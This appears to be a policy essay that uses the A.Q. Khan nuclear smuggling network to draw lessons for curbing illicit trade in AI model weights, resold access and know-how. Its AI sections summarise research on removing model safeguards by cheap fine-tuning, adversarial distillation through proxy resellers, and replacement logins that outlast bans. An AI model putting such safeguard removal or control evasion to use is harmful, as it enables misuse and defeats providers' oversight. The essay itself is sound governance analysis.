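# Lessons from clandestine proliferation networks for controlling illicit trade in AI model weights and know-how

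## What proliferation networks and model markets trade

A proliferation network is a group of people and firms that secretly obtains or sells technology for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. The best known developed from the 1970s around A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who bought parts abroad for a uranium enrichment plant. It later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Buyers turned to such networks because they could not make the goods themselves and supplier countries' export controls prevented them from ordering openly. These controls require exporters to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad.

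In the 2020s a comparable trade grew up around artificial intelligence. Companies limit who may use their most capable AI models and for what, and a market now serves people who want to get around those limits. Its sellers offer stolen logins, abilities copied from other models, trade secrets, and models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Governments and AI companies that want to curb this market can draw on half a century of efforts against nuclear smuggling. It is uncertain how much of that experience applies, chiefly because AI models are files rather than physical machines like centrifuges.

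### Networks, brokers and dual-use parts

*Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical procurement network as a loose web with no clear chain of command. A weapons programme lists what it needs. A procurement organisation at home passes the list to trading companies, some of them abroad, which approach ordinary manufacturers who may have no idea whom they are supplying. The network has to order the goods, pay for them and ship them, and each step tends to leave a trace, such as a price request, a bank transfer or a customs form. Albright and colleagues contrast this with drug trafficking, because a procurement agent has to deal with legitimate suppliers and pass for a normal customer.

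Intermediaries make that possible. A broker connects buyers with suppliers and arranges payment, documents or delivery, often from a small company that can move between countries. A front company hides the real buyer and may be little more than a postal address.

Much of what proliferation networks buy is dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and weapons uses. In September 2008 a US court unsealed an indictment against sixteen people and companies over purchases for Iranian customers through Dubai and Malaysia. The goods included GPS units, microcontrollers and integrated circuits, which all have everyday civilian uses, but parts of the same types had turned up in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. A customs officer can't tell by inspecting a GPS receiver how the buyer plans to use it. Four of the Dubai trading companies shared one address and the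 same two managers, and they divided the orders among themselves so that each company attracted less notice.

Lists of controlled goods work poorly for parts this ordinary. Many states have therefore added a catch-all control, which requires a licence even for unlisted goods when the exporter knows, or hears from the government, that the end use is of concern. But Albright and colleagues estimate that about 120 countries have no general export controls. Some of the trade broke no law. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, remarks that "black" in "nuclear black market" often means shades of grey, citing Alfred Hempel, a German dealer who often sent heavy water (used in some reactors) in loads of just under 1,000 kilograms because larger ones required notification.

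Interdiction means stopping an illicit transfer before it reaches the buyer, by seizure, blocking or disruption. Fitzpatrick treats it as a last resort, for when export controls, limits on nuclear material and shared information have all failed. *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods* (Spector, 2016) proposes pursuing goods even after delivery, which is possible because the physical object still exists somewhere.

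### Weights, access and the ways to alter a model

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The *Glossary* of NTIA, a US government agency, defines them as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output in response to an input. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text or other data and adjust the weights little by little until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights contain much of what that money buys. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, of the research institute RAND, as saying that someone who acquires the weights may be able to use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

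A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about one terabyte. (At two bytes per parameter it would take up two terabytes, and at half a byte, 500 gigabytes.) The Chinese developer Z.AI has already released an open model with a trillion parameters. A one-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, or roughly two and a quarter hours. Running the model is harder than moving it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen specialised chips, far fewer than training requires but more than most people own.

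Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell model access, which lets customers query a model without holding its weights. The provider handles every request, so it can filter inputs and outputs and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without a provider. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional: a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward, and loses sight of what people do with the model.

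People can change or imitate a finished model in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task or changes its behaviour, and it needs far less computing than the original training. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is called adversarial distillation when someone does it at scale through unauthorised access. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this, partly through transfer stations, which are proxy services that resell access to users whom the provider does not serve. Safeguard removal is altering a model, often by fine-tuning, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

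### Four illicit goods

The illicit AI trade involves four goods, which differ in how fully the seller gives them up and whether anyone can reverse the sale.

| Illicit good | What passes to the buyer | Does the seller still have it? | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file, about one terabyte for the example model | Yes | Not reliably; copies may exist anywhere |
| Model access | A login, a key or a connection through a proxy | In part: buyers can share an account, but they draw on the same allowance | Yes for future queries, no for answers already received |
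| Training know-how | Documents and code, or an experienced person's help | Yes, though a person's working hours go to one task at a time | No, though a person can stop helping |
| Safeguard removal | Altered weights, a tool for altering them, or access to an altered model | Yes | Not for files and tools; a host can shut down a service |

Economists call a good rivalrous when one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable when its holder can keep others from using it. A machined part is both. Sastry and colleagues point out that data and algorithms largely lose both qualities once published, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost, even after the original disappears from its website. This difficulty is known as the "copy problem", and it also applies to published weights. Stolen weights may spread less freely at first, because a thief who hopes to sell them at a high price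 has a reason to limit copies, as does a buyer who paid for an advantage over rivals. But one careless holder could make them public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools that trace harmful models in circulation, because prevention alone will not suffice once weights are public.

Providers keep the model when they sell access, which seems to make access much easier to control, but sellers have adapted. According to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, Google's threat researchers found dark-web sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the provider bans the first, so a ban may not end the customer's use. Distillation weakens revocation further, because a buyer who has collected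 enough answers can train another model on them, and closing the account will not undo that.

Know-how includes code, training recipes and design documents, which are as easy to copy as any other file. It also includes tacit knowledge, the skill gained by practice that documents and equipment do not convey, which moves with people. Nuclear buyers paid for both. Fitzpatrick reports that South Africa secretly hired about 25 American reactor operators and technicians in the early 1980s, and that Brazil and Iraq reportedly drew on some of the same German engineers. An engineer who teaches a customer keeps the skill, just as the seller of a file keeps the file, but can teach only a limited number of customers at once.

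The tools for removing safeguards are the cheapest of the four to produce. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model released in 2023, with less than $200 of computing. Closed models are also exposed when the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service with as few as ten examples, for under 20 cents. That figure is hard to reconcile with the view in *MAIAM* that removal is far cheaper when weights are public. A firmer difference is that a provider can delete an altered model from its own servers, whereas an altered copy of an open model can keep passing among people who could not have made it. Both experiments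 used models that are now old and small. Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the risk at the frontier, because the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to fine-tune and run.

### The argument from analogy

The case for borrowing from nuclear experience is an argument by analogy, and it is easier to test when its steps stand apart:

1. Proliferation networks depended on scarce goods, few brokers and visible logistics.
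2. Certain methods of detection and interdiction worked because they exploited those features.
3. The trade in AI models shares some of those features.
4. Some of those methods will therefore carry over to the trade in models.

The evidence for what the networks depended on comes from court files, official inquiries and inspectors' findings. Fitzpatrick counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that did deals with Khan. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting states coordinate their controls. But these records describe only the networks that investigators found, so a quieter network with more brokers would be missing from them. The features also varied between goods. GPS receivers were never scarce, and Khan's network had a good that could be copied, since it put centrifuge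 designs on computer disks. Albright and colleagues rank payments among the hardest parts of the trade to detect.

That last detail bears on how different the two trades are. Fitzpatrick judges that the disks, together with free sales of equipment, significantly lowered the technical barriers to a bomb. Sastry and colleagues draw on historical work by Kemp and by Ouagrham-Gormley to argue that design information has often not been enough on its own. They also argue that the release of model weights has "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation" because it lets a moderately skilled person skip the most expensive step. The disagreement is partly about know-how, and only close study of what buyers managed to build can narrow it.

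Records of individual cases are poor evidence of whether particular methods worked because of these features. An indictment can show what a network bought, but rarely what it would have bought had nobody intervened. In the Dubai case, the United States reportedly learned of the main trading company in March 2005 and pressed the United Arab Emirates, which closed the company two years later. By then a Malaysian operation was growing, and it appears to have replaced the Dubai one entirely. The closure could count as a success or only as a relocation. Albright and colleagues claim only that trade controls have slowed and complicated procurement, which gave diplomacy more time. Trade statistics from before and after a control took effect can test that claim better than a single prosecution can.

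The evidence that the two trades resemble each other is recent and varied, consisting of studies of market listings and prices, government advisories, trade-secret prosecutions and technical tests. Sastry and colleagues provide a rough starting point, grading the inputs and output of AI training on four properties that make something easier to govern. Computing hardware scores high on all four. A trained model scores high for concentration of supply, medium for excludability, and low for how easily anyone can detect or quantify it. By these grades, few firms can make a model, as with centrifuge parts, but its movement is very hard to see. The grades are expert judgements from February 2024 rather than measurements, and they rate the model separately from the machines that run it. A buyer of the example model still needs those few dozen chips, which somebody has to order, pay for, ship and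 install.

The conclusion does not automatically apply to every method. A customs search requires a physical shipment, whereas know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity before or during service, require only a seller who deals with the customer. These checks therefore seem better suited to controlling access to a model than to controlling a file already in circulation. Trials against the model trade itself are the most direct evidence, but they have to measure more than whether a method blocks its target. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without providing a supervised alternative pushes users towards unmonitored informal channels and foreign providers. If that is right, a method could transfer successfully to the model trade and still leave the authorities knowing less about that trade than before.

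## How the Khan network bought, built and sold

A.Q. Khan bought parts for the enrichment plant at Kahuta, which Pakistan built after India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plant used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the type of uranium that bombs and most reactors need. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links thousands of them into groups called cascades.

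Khan ordered much of the equipment from Europe through middlemen, some of whom had known him when he lived in the Netherlands. This account comes from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory and later became his deputy. Malaysian police questioned Tahir, and the country's Inspector General of Police (2004) published a summary of what he told them.

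Some purchases began as ordinary trade. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, worked from 1972 to 1985 for Leybold-Heraeus, a maker of vacuum equipment. He testified at his trial that Khan had visited the company with a Pakistani delegation in 1976. Lerch then travelled to Pakistan twice a year between 1977 and 1981 to give technical advice, while the sales department settled the contracts. He insisted that he had thought only of nuclear energy. US Consulate Frankfurt's *Defendant Testifies on Relationship with A.Q. Khan in Export Control Trial* (2008) notes that he never explained how he could advise on the goods without knowing the nature of the deals.

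### From importing to exporting

Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), describe how Khan's network gradually moved from buying to selling. Khan already had manufacturing drawings, suppliers who had filled such orders before, and centrifuges that Pakistan had retired. Exports earned him money and gave his foreign partners more work. Albright and Hinderstein add that he held pan-Islamic views and resented Western controls on nuclear technology. He showed his contempt for those controls in technical journal articles in the late 1980s, which they suspect also served as advertising.

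Iran became the first major customer in 1987. Tahir said he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran in 1994 or 1995. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went into the Dubai apartment where Khan stayed. Khan also approached Iraq in late 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample. Daniel Salisbury reports in *AQ Khan Redux*, a 2023 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that North Korea is believed to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. These deals mostly involved second-hand machines, samples and drawings, but Libya wanted a complete plant.

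### The Libyan order

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reconstructed the Libyan purchases after Libya gave up its weapons programme. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Khan first offered centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official judged it too demanding for the country. A later deal, from talks between 1989 and 1991, gave Libya information but no complete centrifuge, and the Libyans felt they had overpaid.

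They still returned in 1995. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges, a Pakistani model with an aluminium rotor, and parts for 200 more. Two P2 machines arrived in September 2000. The P2 has a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, which lets it spin faster and enrich more uranium. Libya ordered 5,000 P2s and later raised the order to 10,000.

A P2 contains roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. The network also supplied weapon design documents and a precision workshop, known as Machine Shop 1001, where Libya could make its own parts.

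Khan's partners spread the manufacturing over about half a dozen main workshops, choosing each for the materials and machines a part required. The IAEA lists 13 countries through which equipment or components came, including Japan, South Korea and Liechtenstein. The workshops imported metal, machine tools or subcomponents, made their parts and sent them to Dubai under false end-user certificates, which misstated who would use the goods. The network repackaged the parts there and shipped them to Libya. Most of the items that inspectors found in Libya had passed through Dubai's free zone, some of them more than once.

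The network favoured countries with capable industry and weak export controls. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Turkey and South Africa did. Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership even helped the smugglers, because other members hardly checked the final use of goods they sent to Turkish and South African companies.

The best known workshop was Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company with about 30 permanent staff. Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey, but he instead brought SCOPE an order worth about 13 million ringgit (then about $3.4 million) and described the parts as oil and gas equipment. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and police found that the grades were not on any control list. The factory's records list 14 types of component. Albright and Hinderstein put its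 share at 15 per cent of the components destined for Libya.

Tahir sent Urs Tinner, a Swiss technician, to run production. Tinner took back each drawing once the workers had finished the part, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his own personnel file. SCOPE's paperwork showed deliveries only as far as Dubai. In one case, the packing list named one Dubai company, but Tinner redirected the goods to another.

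SCOPE sent four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying parts from the fourth consignment to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account that Salisbury repeats, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers, and US military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. The police inventory covers nine types of part, including casings for 2,208 centrifuges. The total was about 25,400 pieces, or about 2.5 per cent of the million parts the full order required.

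The search missed Turkish-made goods for the Libyan project, which stayed on board and reached Libya. Two weeks later, Tahir arranged another Turkish delivery through Dubai. The seizure did disrupt a shipment from South Africa, where eleven containers of gas-handling equipment were ready to go. According to Tahir, the network had planned to fly them north but dropped the plan after the news from Taranto. South African authorities found the containers in September 2004.

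Libya renounced its weapons programme on 19 December 2003. Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court (Bundesstrafgericht), in its *Urteil vom 25. September 2012*, named the seizure as the event that led to this decision. Salisbury describes a more limited effect, saying the seized parts gave American and British negotiators tangible proof they could use without exposing some of their sources.

### The members and how replaceable they were

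Tahir described a loose network without a rigid hierarchy. But the IAEA's findings suggest that its parts were unequal, because one source supplied all the centrifuge know-how while intermediaries arranged manufacturing and delivery. Nobody measured how easily the network could have replaced each man, so the third column below is an inference from his skills and from what happened when someone failed or dropped out.

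| Member | What he supplied | How replaceable | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Designs, Pakistani centrifuges, contact with buyers | Hardest to replace, at least until others held his designs | Confessed in 2004 and received a pardon; never tried |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Coordination, payments, shipping through Dubai | Hard at short notice | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
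| Friedrich Tinner | Valves, vacuum expertise, contacts with suppliers | Hard; he had decades of specialist experience | Pleaded guilty in 2012; 24 months, suspended, and a fine |
| Urs Tinner | Production at SCOPE, training, digitised drawings | Fairly easy; he was himself a substitute | Pleaded guilty in 2012; 50 months, covered by earlier detention |
| Marco Tinner | Administration, storage containers | Easy; mostly office work | Pleaded guilty in 2012; 41 months, covered by earlier detention, and a fine |
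| Gotthard Lerch | Piping and gas-handling systems | Disputed | Pleaded guilty in 2008; five and a half years, with no further time in prison |
| Gerhard Wisser | A machine for shaping metal tubes; management of work in South Africa | Moderate; a trusted go-between | Pleaded guilty in 2007; suspended prison terms and three years' supervision |
| Johan Meyer | Equipment for feeding gas into centrifuges and withdrawing it | Moderate; his work required an elaborate workshop | Admitted his role and became a prosecution witness |
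| Peter and Paul Griffin | Peter: plans, a lathe and a furnace for Libya's workshop. Paul: management of a Dubai trading company | Fairly easy in Peter's case | Accused only; never prosecuted |

Peter Griffin's case is the clearest example of substitution. He wrote a feasibility study for the Malaysian factory, but according to Tahir he proved unsuitable as its consultant, and Urs Tinner took the job. Tinner then installed a machine of the model Griffin had recommended.

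Meyer's company, Tradefin Engineering, tried and failed to make the rotors, the network's most difficult component, from maraging steel. The IAEA found that Libya never received any rotating parts for its P2 order, and without rotors the thousands of casings and flanges were useless as centrifuges. The network could replace a consultant or trading company within months, but it did not find another source of rotors.

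Lerch's role is harder to determine. His judge said that he had not been a leading player, while the prosecutor, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *German guilty of aiding Libya with nukes*, spoke of "highly exclusive special knowledge". According to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008), the same prosecutor told the court that Lerch had helped Libya without belonging to Khan's network. Yet Lerch admitted to being a long-time associate of Khan, and the group was so loose that membership depended partly on how it was defined.

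Khan became less essential as his designs were copied onto disks. According to Tahir, Urs Tinner digitised the centrifuge drawings and the Libyans received a set. IAEA inspectors also found electronic files on weapon design. Albright and Hinderstein warn that such files could become the core of a new network.

### Who knew what they were making

Some suppliers knew what their work was for, others did not, and several had strong reasons to suspect it. Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's managers had been deceived. They showed photographs of the seized parts to the country's nuclear experts, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge and thought they might fit many industrial or household machines. Horst Pütter, a German-appointed expert from the enrichment company Urenco, examined equipment recovered from Libya and plans found in South Africa and ruled out any purpose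 other than high enrichment for weapons. The two opinions are compatible, because Pütter could study a larger set of equipment along with the plans, while the Malaysian experts saw only pictures of a few stationary parts, about as little as a factory sees when it makes one component in seven.

The police finding still calls for some caution. The prime minister's son co-owned the company that made the parts, as the Mail & Guardian reported. His father promised an inquiry "without fear or favour", as quoted in Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*. But Lim, an opposition politician, pointed out that the police had dismissed the allegation as baseless only two weeks before they published their findings.

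The Bundesstrafgericht set out statements by the Tinners that show their knowledge growing over several years. Friedrich conceded that he realised after Pakistan's bomb tests in May 1998 that Khan's talk of peaceful enrichment was untrue. That October he discussed buying equipment to make all the parts for 2,000 "machines" a year, which he admitted were probably centrifuges. Urs said he began to suspect Libya's involvement when a trainee electrician let slip that he lived there. From 1997 Marco used a code name at Tahir's request, and he later noticed increasingly "curious" items on his brother's shopping lists. None of the three admitted knowing from the start that Libya was the customer, but Tahir claimed that all the contractors knew. The judges had no doubt that the family had acted intentionally.

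The other defendants at first denied involvement but later admitted guilt. In 2004 Wisser told German police that his company had done no business with Libya, but three years later he pleaded guilty to making systems for Libya's centrifuge plant. He also admitted forging order forms in 1995 to obtain vacuum equipment for Pakistan, according to the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007). Leybold-Heraeus, Lerch's former employer, made that equipment. Lerch denied everything in July 2008 and confessed three months later.

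### Prices and quality

The total price of the Libyan order is uncertain. In a story Salisbury repeats from the memoirs of former CIA director George Tenet, American officials told the Libyans that Khan had charged them $100 million, and the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. On either figure, SCOPE received about 2 to 3 per cent of the money for about 15 per cent of the parts. Its parts were among the simpler ones and the price covered much else, but the gap was large enough that intermediaries could have made substantial profits.

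Bank records give firmer figures for the Tinners. A court-appointed expert found that Tahir's orders brought 22.5 million Swiss francs into their accounts and those of their companies between 1996 and October 2002, and that almost 9.3 million went out to suppliers. Marco said freight, travel and failed investments used up some of the difference, but he admitted to "a certain profit". One bank asked him to justify its customer's income, and in January 2003 he invented two orders to satisfy it. The bank accepted the papers and took no action.

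Early estimates of such earnings could be far too high. Before his first trial, Lerch was accused of receiving $34 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German Trial Promises a Look Into the Nuclear Black Market*. The eventual settlement required him to pay €3.5 million (then about $4.7 million), the estimated value of his earnings.

Khan's customers and suppliers could not sue, so they had to rely on trust, and both had reason to feel cheated. Customers had few ways to enforce quality. Much of what Khan sold was second-hand Pakistani equipment, some of it so poor that he had to send replacements. Pütter counted about 20,000 P2 parts in the material from Libya but could not have assembled one working P2 from them. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* reports that judges believed the Tinner family, which supplied the network, turned to the CIA in 2003 largely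 out of fear and a need for money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay.

### In court

Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted six men: Lerch, Wisser, Wisser's employee Daniel Geiges, and the three Tinners. All six made plea agreements. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people in the network.

Lerch's first trial opened in Mannheim in March 2006, but a court in Stuttgart gave the verdict in October 2008, after a change in the law moved jurisdiction from the state to the federal level. US Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) records a prosecutor's explanation of the settlement to American diplomats. She said Germany had sent 15 requests for legal assistance, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded properly. Others, including the United States and Britain, had answered partly or not at all. South Africa's refusal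 did the most harm to the case because so much of the evidence was there.

South Africa had received more help with its case. Its National Prosecuting Authority (2007) thanked six governments, including those of the United States and Britain, for evidence or other assistance. Wisser's plea agreement contained affidavits from a senior US energy official and two weapons-laboratory experts, according to US Embassy Pretoria's *AQ Khan Trial* (2007). Governments could evidently share evidence when they wished to. The plea also avoided a trial that might have lasted three years and revealed highly sensitive material, as Mail & Guardian's *Progress in Wisser nuke trial* (2007) noted. Geiges, who was gravely ill with cancer, received a 13-year suspended sentence in February 2008 and agreed to tell police everything he knew, according to Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008).

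The Swiss government itself destroyed much of the evidence. Investigators had sent 22 requests for assistance to 17 countries and seized a large collection of files from the Tinners, including nuclear designs. In November 2007 the cabinet ordered this material destroyed, citing the danger of proliferation. The United States was pressing it to either hand over the files or destroy them. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files. The cabinet also refused to let the Tinners be prosecuted for working for a foreign intelligence service. The case survived partly because in December 2008 a prosecutor came across a copy of the police's final report, with 39 folders of attachments, in an archive.

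The Swiss Federal Criminal Court accepted the plea agreement reluctantly. Its judges thought the crimes deserved about five years in prison, and considerably more for Friedrich. But prosecutors told them they would struggle to prove the charges in an ordinary trial, and some of the offences were close to the time limit for prosecution. None of the six convicted men went back to prison after his plea. Albright and Rietz see the conviction as a strong deterrent, which is hard to square with their own observation that most of the alleged criminals hardly suffered adequate punishment.

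Prosecutions elsewhere barely began. Malaysian police argued that SCOPE had broken no law because Malaysia did not control such components, and they shifted attention to the Europeans. Pakistan detained many people but had prosecuted none of them by early 2005.

### What the Pakistani state knew

Khan declared in 2004 that he had acted alone, an account that protected the state that pardoned him. He later claimed that he had only followed government orders, which helped to repair his reputation.

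Researchers disagree less about Libya than about Khan's wider relationship with the Pakistani government. Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan sold to Libya and Iran without government authority and that in North Korea he went beyond what the government had approved. In a 2005 thesis summarised by FAS, an American research group, Christopher Clary also describes a loss of state control over nuclear technology. But Albright and Hinderstein report that many experts doubted Khan's claim to have acted alone, and they accuse successive Pakistani governments of denying any illicit trade and of blocking investigations for almost two decades.

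Tahir said Khan had told him that uranium and complete centrifuges were flown directly from Pakistan to Libya. Such shipments suggest that either officials helped Khan or nobody supervised his laboratory closely enough to stop him. Pakistan could have narrowed the possibilities by letting outsiders question Khan directly, but it accepted only written questions from the IAEA.

### How far the evidence reaches

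IAEA inspectors graded their confidence in a state's account. They called an account "consistent" when it matched the information they had, and "not inconsistent" when too little information survived to confirm it. They found Libya's account of the P2 order "consistent", because they could compare it with equipment, payment records, shipping documents and interviews, but found its account of how it had acquired centrifuge technology overall only "not inconsistent".

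Tahir's statements link much of the other evidence, but he made them in detention and had good reason to emphasise other people's roles. The Swiss judges found no sign that anyone had formally obliged him to tell the truth as a witness, and said that his statements could not count as full testimony. Delivery notes, bank transfers and SCOPE's logo on the boxes support his account of the Malaysian shipments. For private meetings, such as those at which he said contractors learned about Libya, the only evidence is often his account and the contractors' conflicting ones. The plea agreements do little to settle these conflicts, because each court checked negotiated admissions against the file instead of hearing all the evidence.

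Sources give different sizes for the planned plant. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, but a diagram on Marco Tinner's computer showed 5,832 connected, and another planning document showed 7,100. Pütter calculated that 5,832 centrifuges could produce material for almost three warheads a month. Over a year, that would be several times the output Albright and Hinderstein expected from all 10,000.

The record of this network has gaps, even though investigators caught it and its last customer cooperated. News of the BBC China seizure became public early enough for some members to destroy documents. Albright and Hinderstein thought in 2005 that workshops might have made more enrichment components that never went to Libya and may have reached an unidentified customer.

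## Why intelligence services did not stop the networks sooner

Dutch officials had reason to suspect A.Q. Khan in 1975, 28 years before the BBC China seizure. In between, intelligence services in several countries learned a good deal about his suppliers and customers, but he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Intelligence can fail in four ways. A service may not collect the information it needs. It may collect the pieces but leave them unconnected in separate files. Its analysts may connect the pieces but misjudge what they mean. Or the analysts may be right and the government may choose not to act. These failures need different remedies, since better surveillance does not help when a government already knows about a network and has decided to wait.

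| When | What officials learned | What Khan was doing | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | A colleague suspected him of spying; the damage became clear only in 1979 | Taking designs to Pakistan and buying parts | Misjudging, then not connecting |
| 1985–87 | US officials traced purchases to his agents | Buying for Pakistan; first deal with Iran | Choosing not to act |
| Early 1990s | Western services suspected Pakistani help to Iran | Continuing to help Iran | Not connecting |
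| Mid-1990s | Inspectors found his 1990 offer to Iraq | Shipping centrifuges to Iran; negotiating with Libya | Not collecting, then not connecting |
| 2000–03 | British and US services followed the Libyan order | Equipping Libya | Choosing not to act, for a time |

### Khan at Urenco

From 1972 to 1975 Khan worked in Amsterdam for FDO, an engineering laboratory under contract to Urenco, the joint enrichment company of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He saw secret centrifuge designs largely because of a mistake, according to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair. His clearance covered only papers marked "restricted", but after a misunderstanding he began to receive secret ones too, and he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He took documents home, and colleagues saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. The vetting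 dealt with access to classified papers and did not consider whether someone might help another country build a bomb, yet officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see such material. In the 1970s officials may not have thought of Pakistan as a risk.

Khan lost his place on the centrifuge project in 1975, when security concerns came to light. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, was also concerned. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) established that he telephoned FDO's parent company twice without giving his name, the first time in 1975. On 9 September 1976, nine months after Khan had left for Pakistan, Veerman gave the company's directors a detailed account, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, present. He said Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings and had offered him free trips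 to Pakistan.

The BVD next interviewed Veerman in July 1979. By then he had lost his job, and he told the officers that a director had advised him to burn a letter from Khan because it could endanger the company if the police got hold of it. When someone at the service looked in 1984 for a proper report of the 1976 conversation, there was none.

Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation for the inaction. He told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could follow him and learn more. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reports that he also said the CIA intervened again in the 1980s, after an appeal court had overturned Khan's four-year sentence on procedural grounds. According to Rediff (2005), Lubbers also said that the BVD had asked his ministry to hold off.

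If Lubbers was right, the first missed chance to stop Khan was a deliberate choice. But he was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and a US State Department spokesman declined to discuss his account, according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*. An early press account, Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, reports that the BVD opened an inquiry and Khan left before it got far. The New York Times had reported two CIA interventions before Lubbers spoke, but Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005) dates the first to the late 1970s, when Khan was already living in Pakistan. The court's file on Khan might have helped, but it has disappeared. The judge who convicted him suspected the CIA, according to Dawn, while Dutch archive inspectors thought it plausible that the court had destroyed the file under its normal rules.

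If the CIA was following Khan from 1975, it seems to have told few people. The British file dates the discovery of how serious his actions were to 1979, and until then he could travel freely to the Netherlands. By late 1978 Britain and the United States were secretly working together against Pakistan's purchases and had found traces of its buying organisations. The American telegrams about this campaign in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* do not mention Khan by name. The National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions"* describes other records from 1978 and 1979 that do.

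Misjudgement is therefore the better-supported explanation for 1975, though a CIA request remains possible. From September 1976 the problem was more a failure to connect the evidence. The BVD had heard a witness describe espionage, and Pakistan was buying 6,200 steel tubes from a factory that Khan visited, but nearly three years passed before the service went back to the witness.

### The Afghan war

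In 1979 President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan over the Kahuta plant, as US law required. Two years later the Reagan administration and Congress waived that law because Pakistan was passing American aid to fighters opposing the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Records in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show, for example, that in autumn 1985 American and West German diplomats were exchanging messages about a Pakistani firm, Multinational Inc., that was trying to buy aluminium tubes for Khan's centrifuges.

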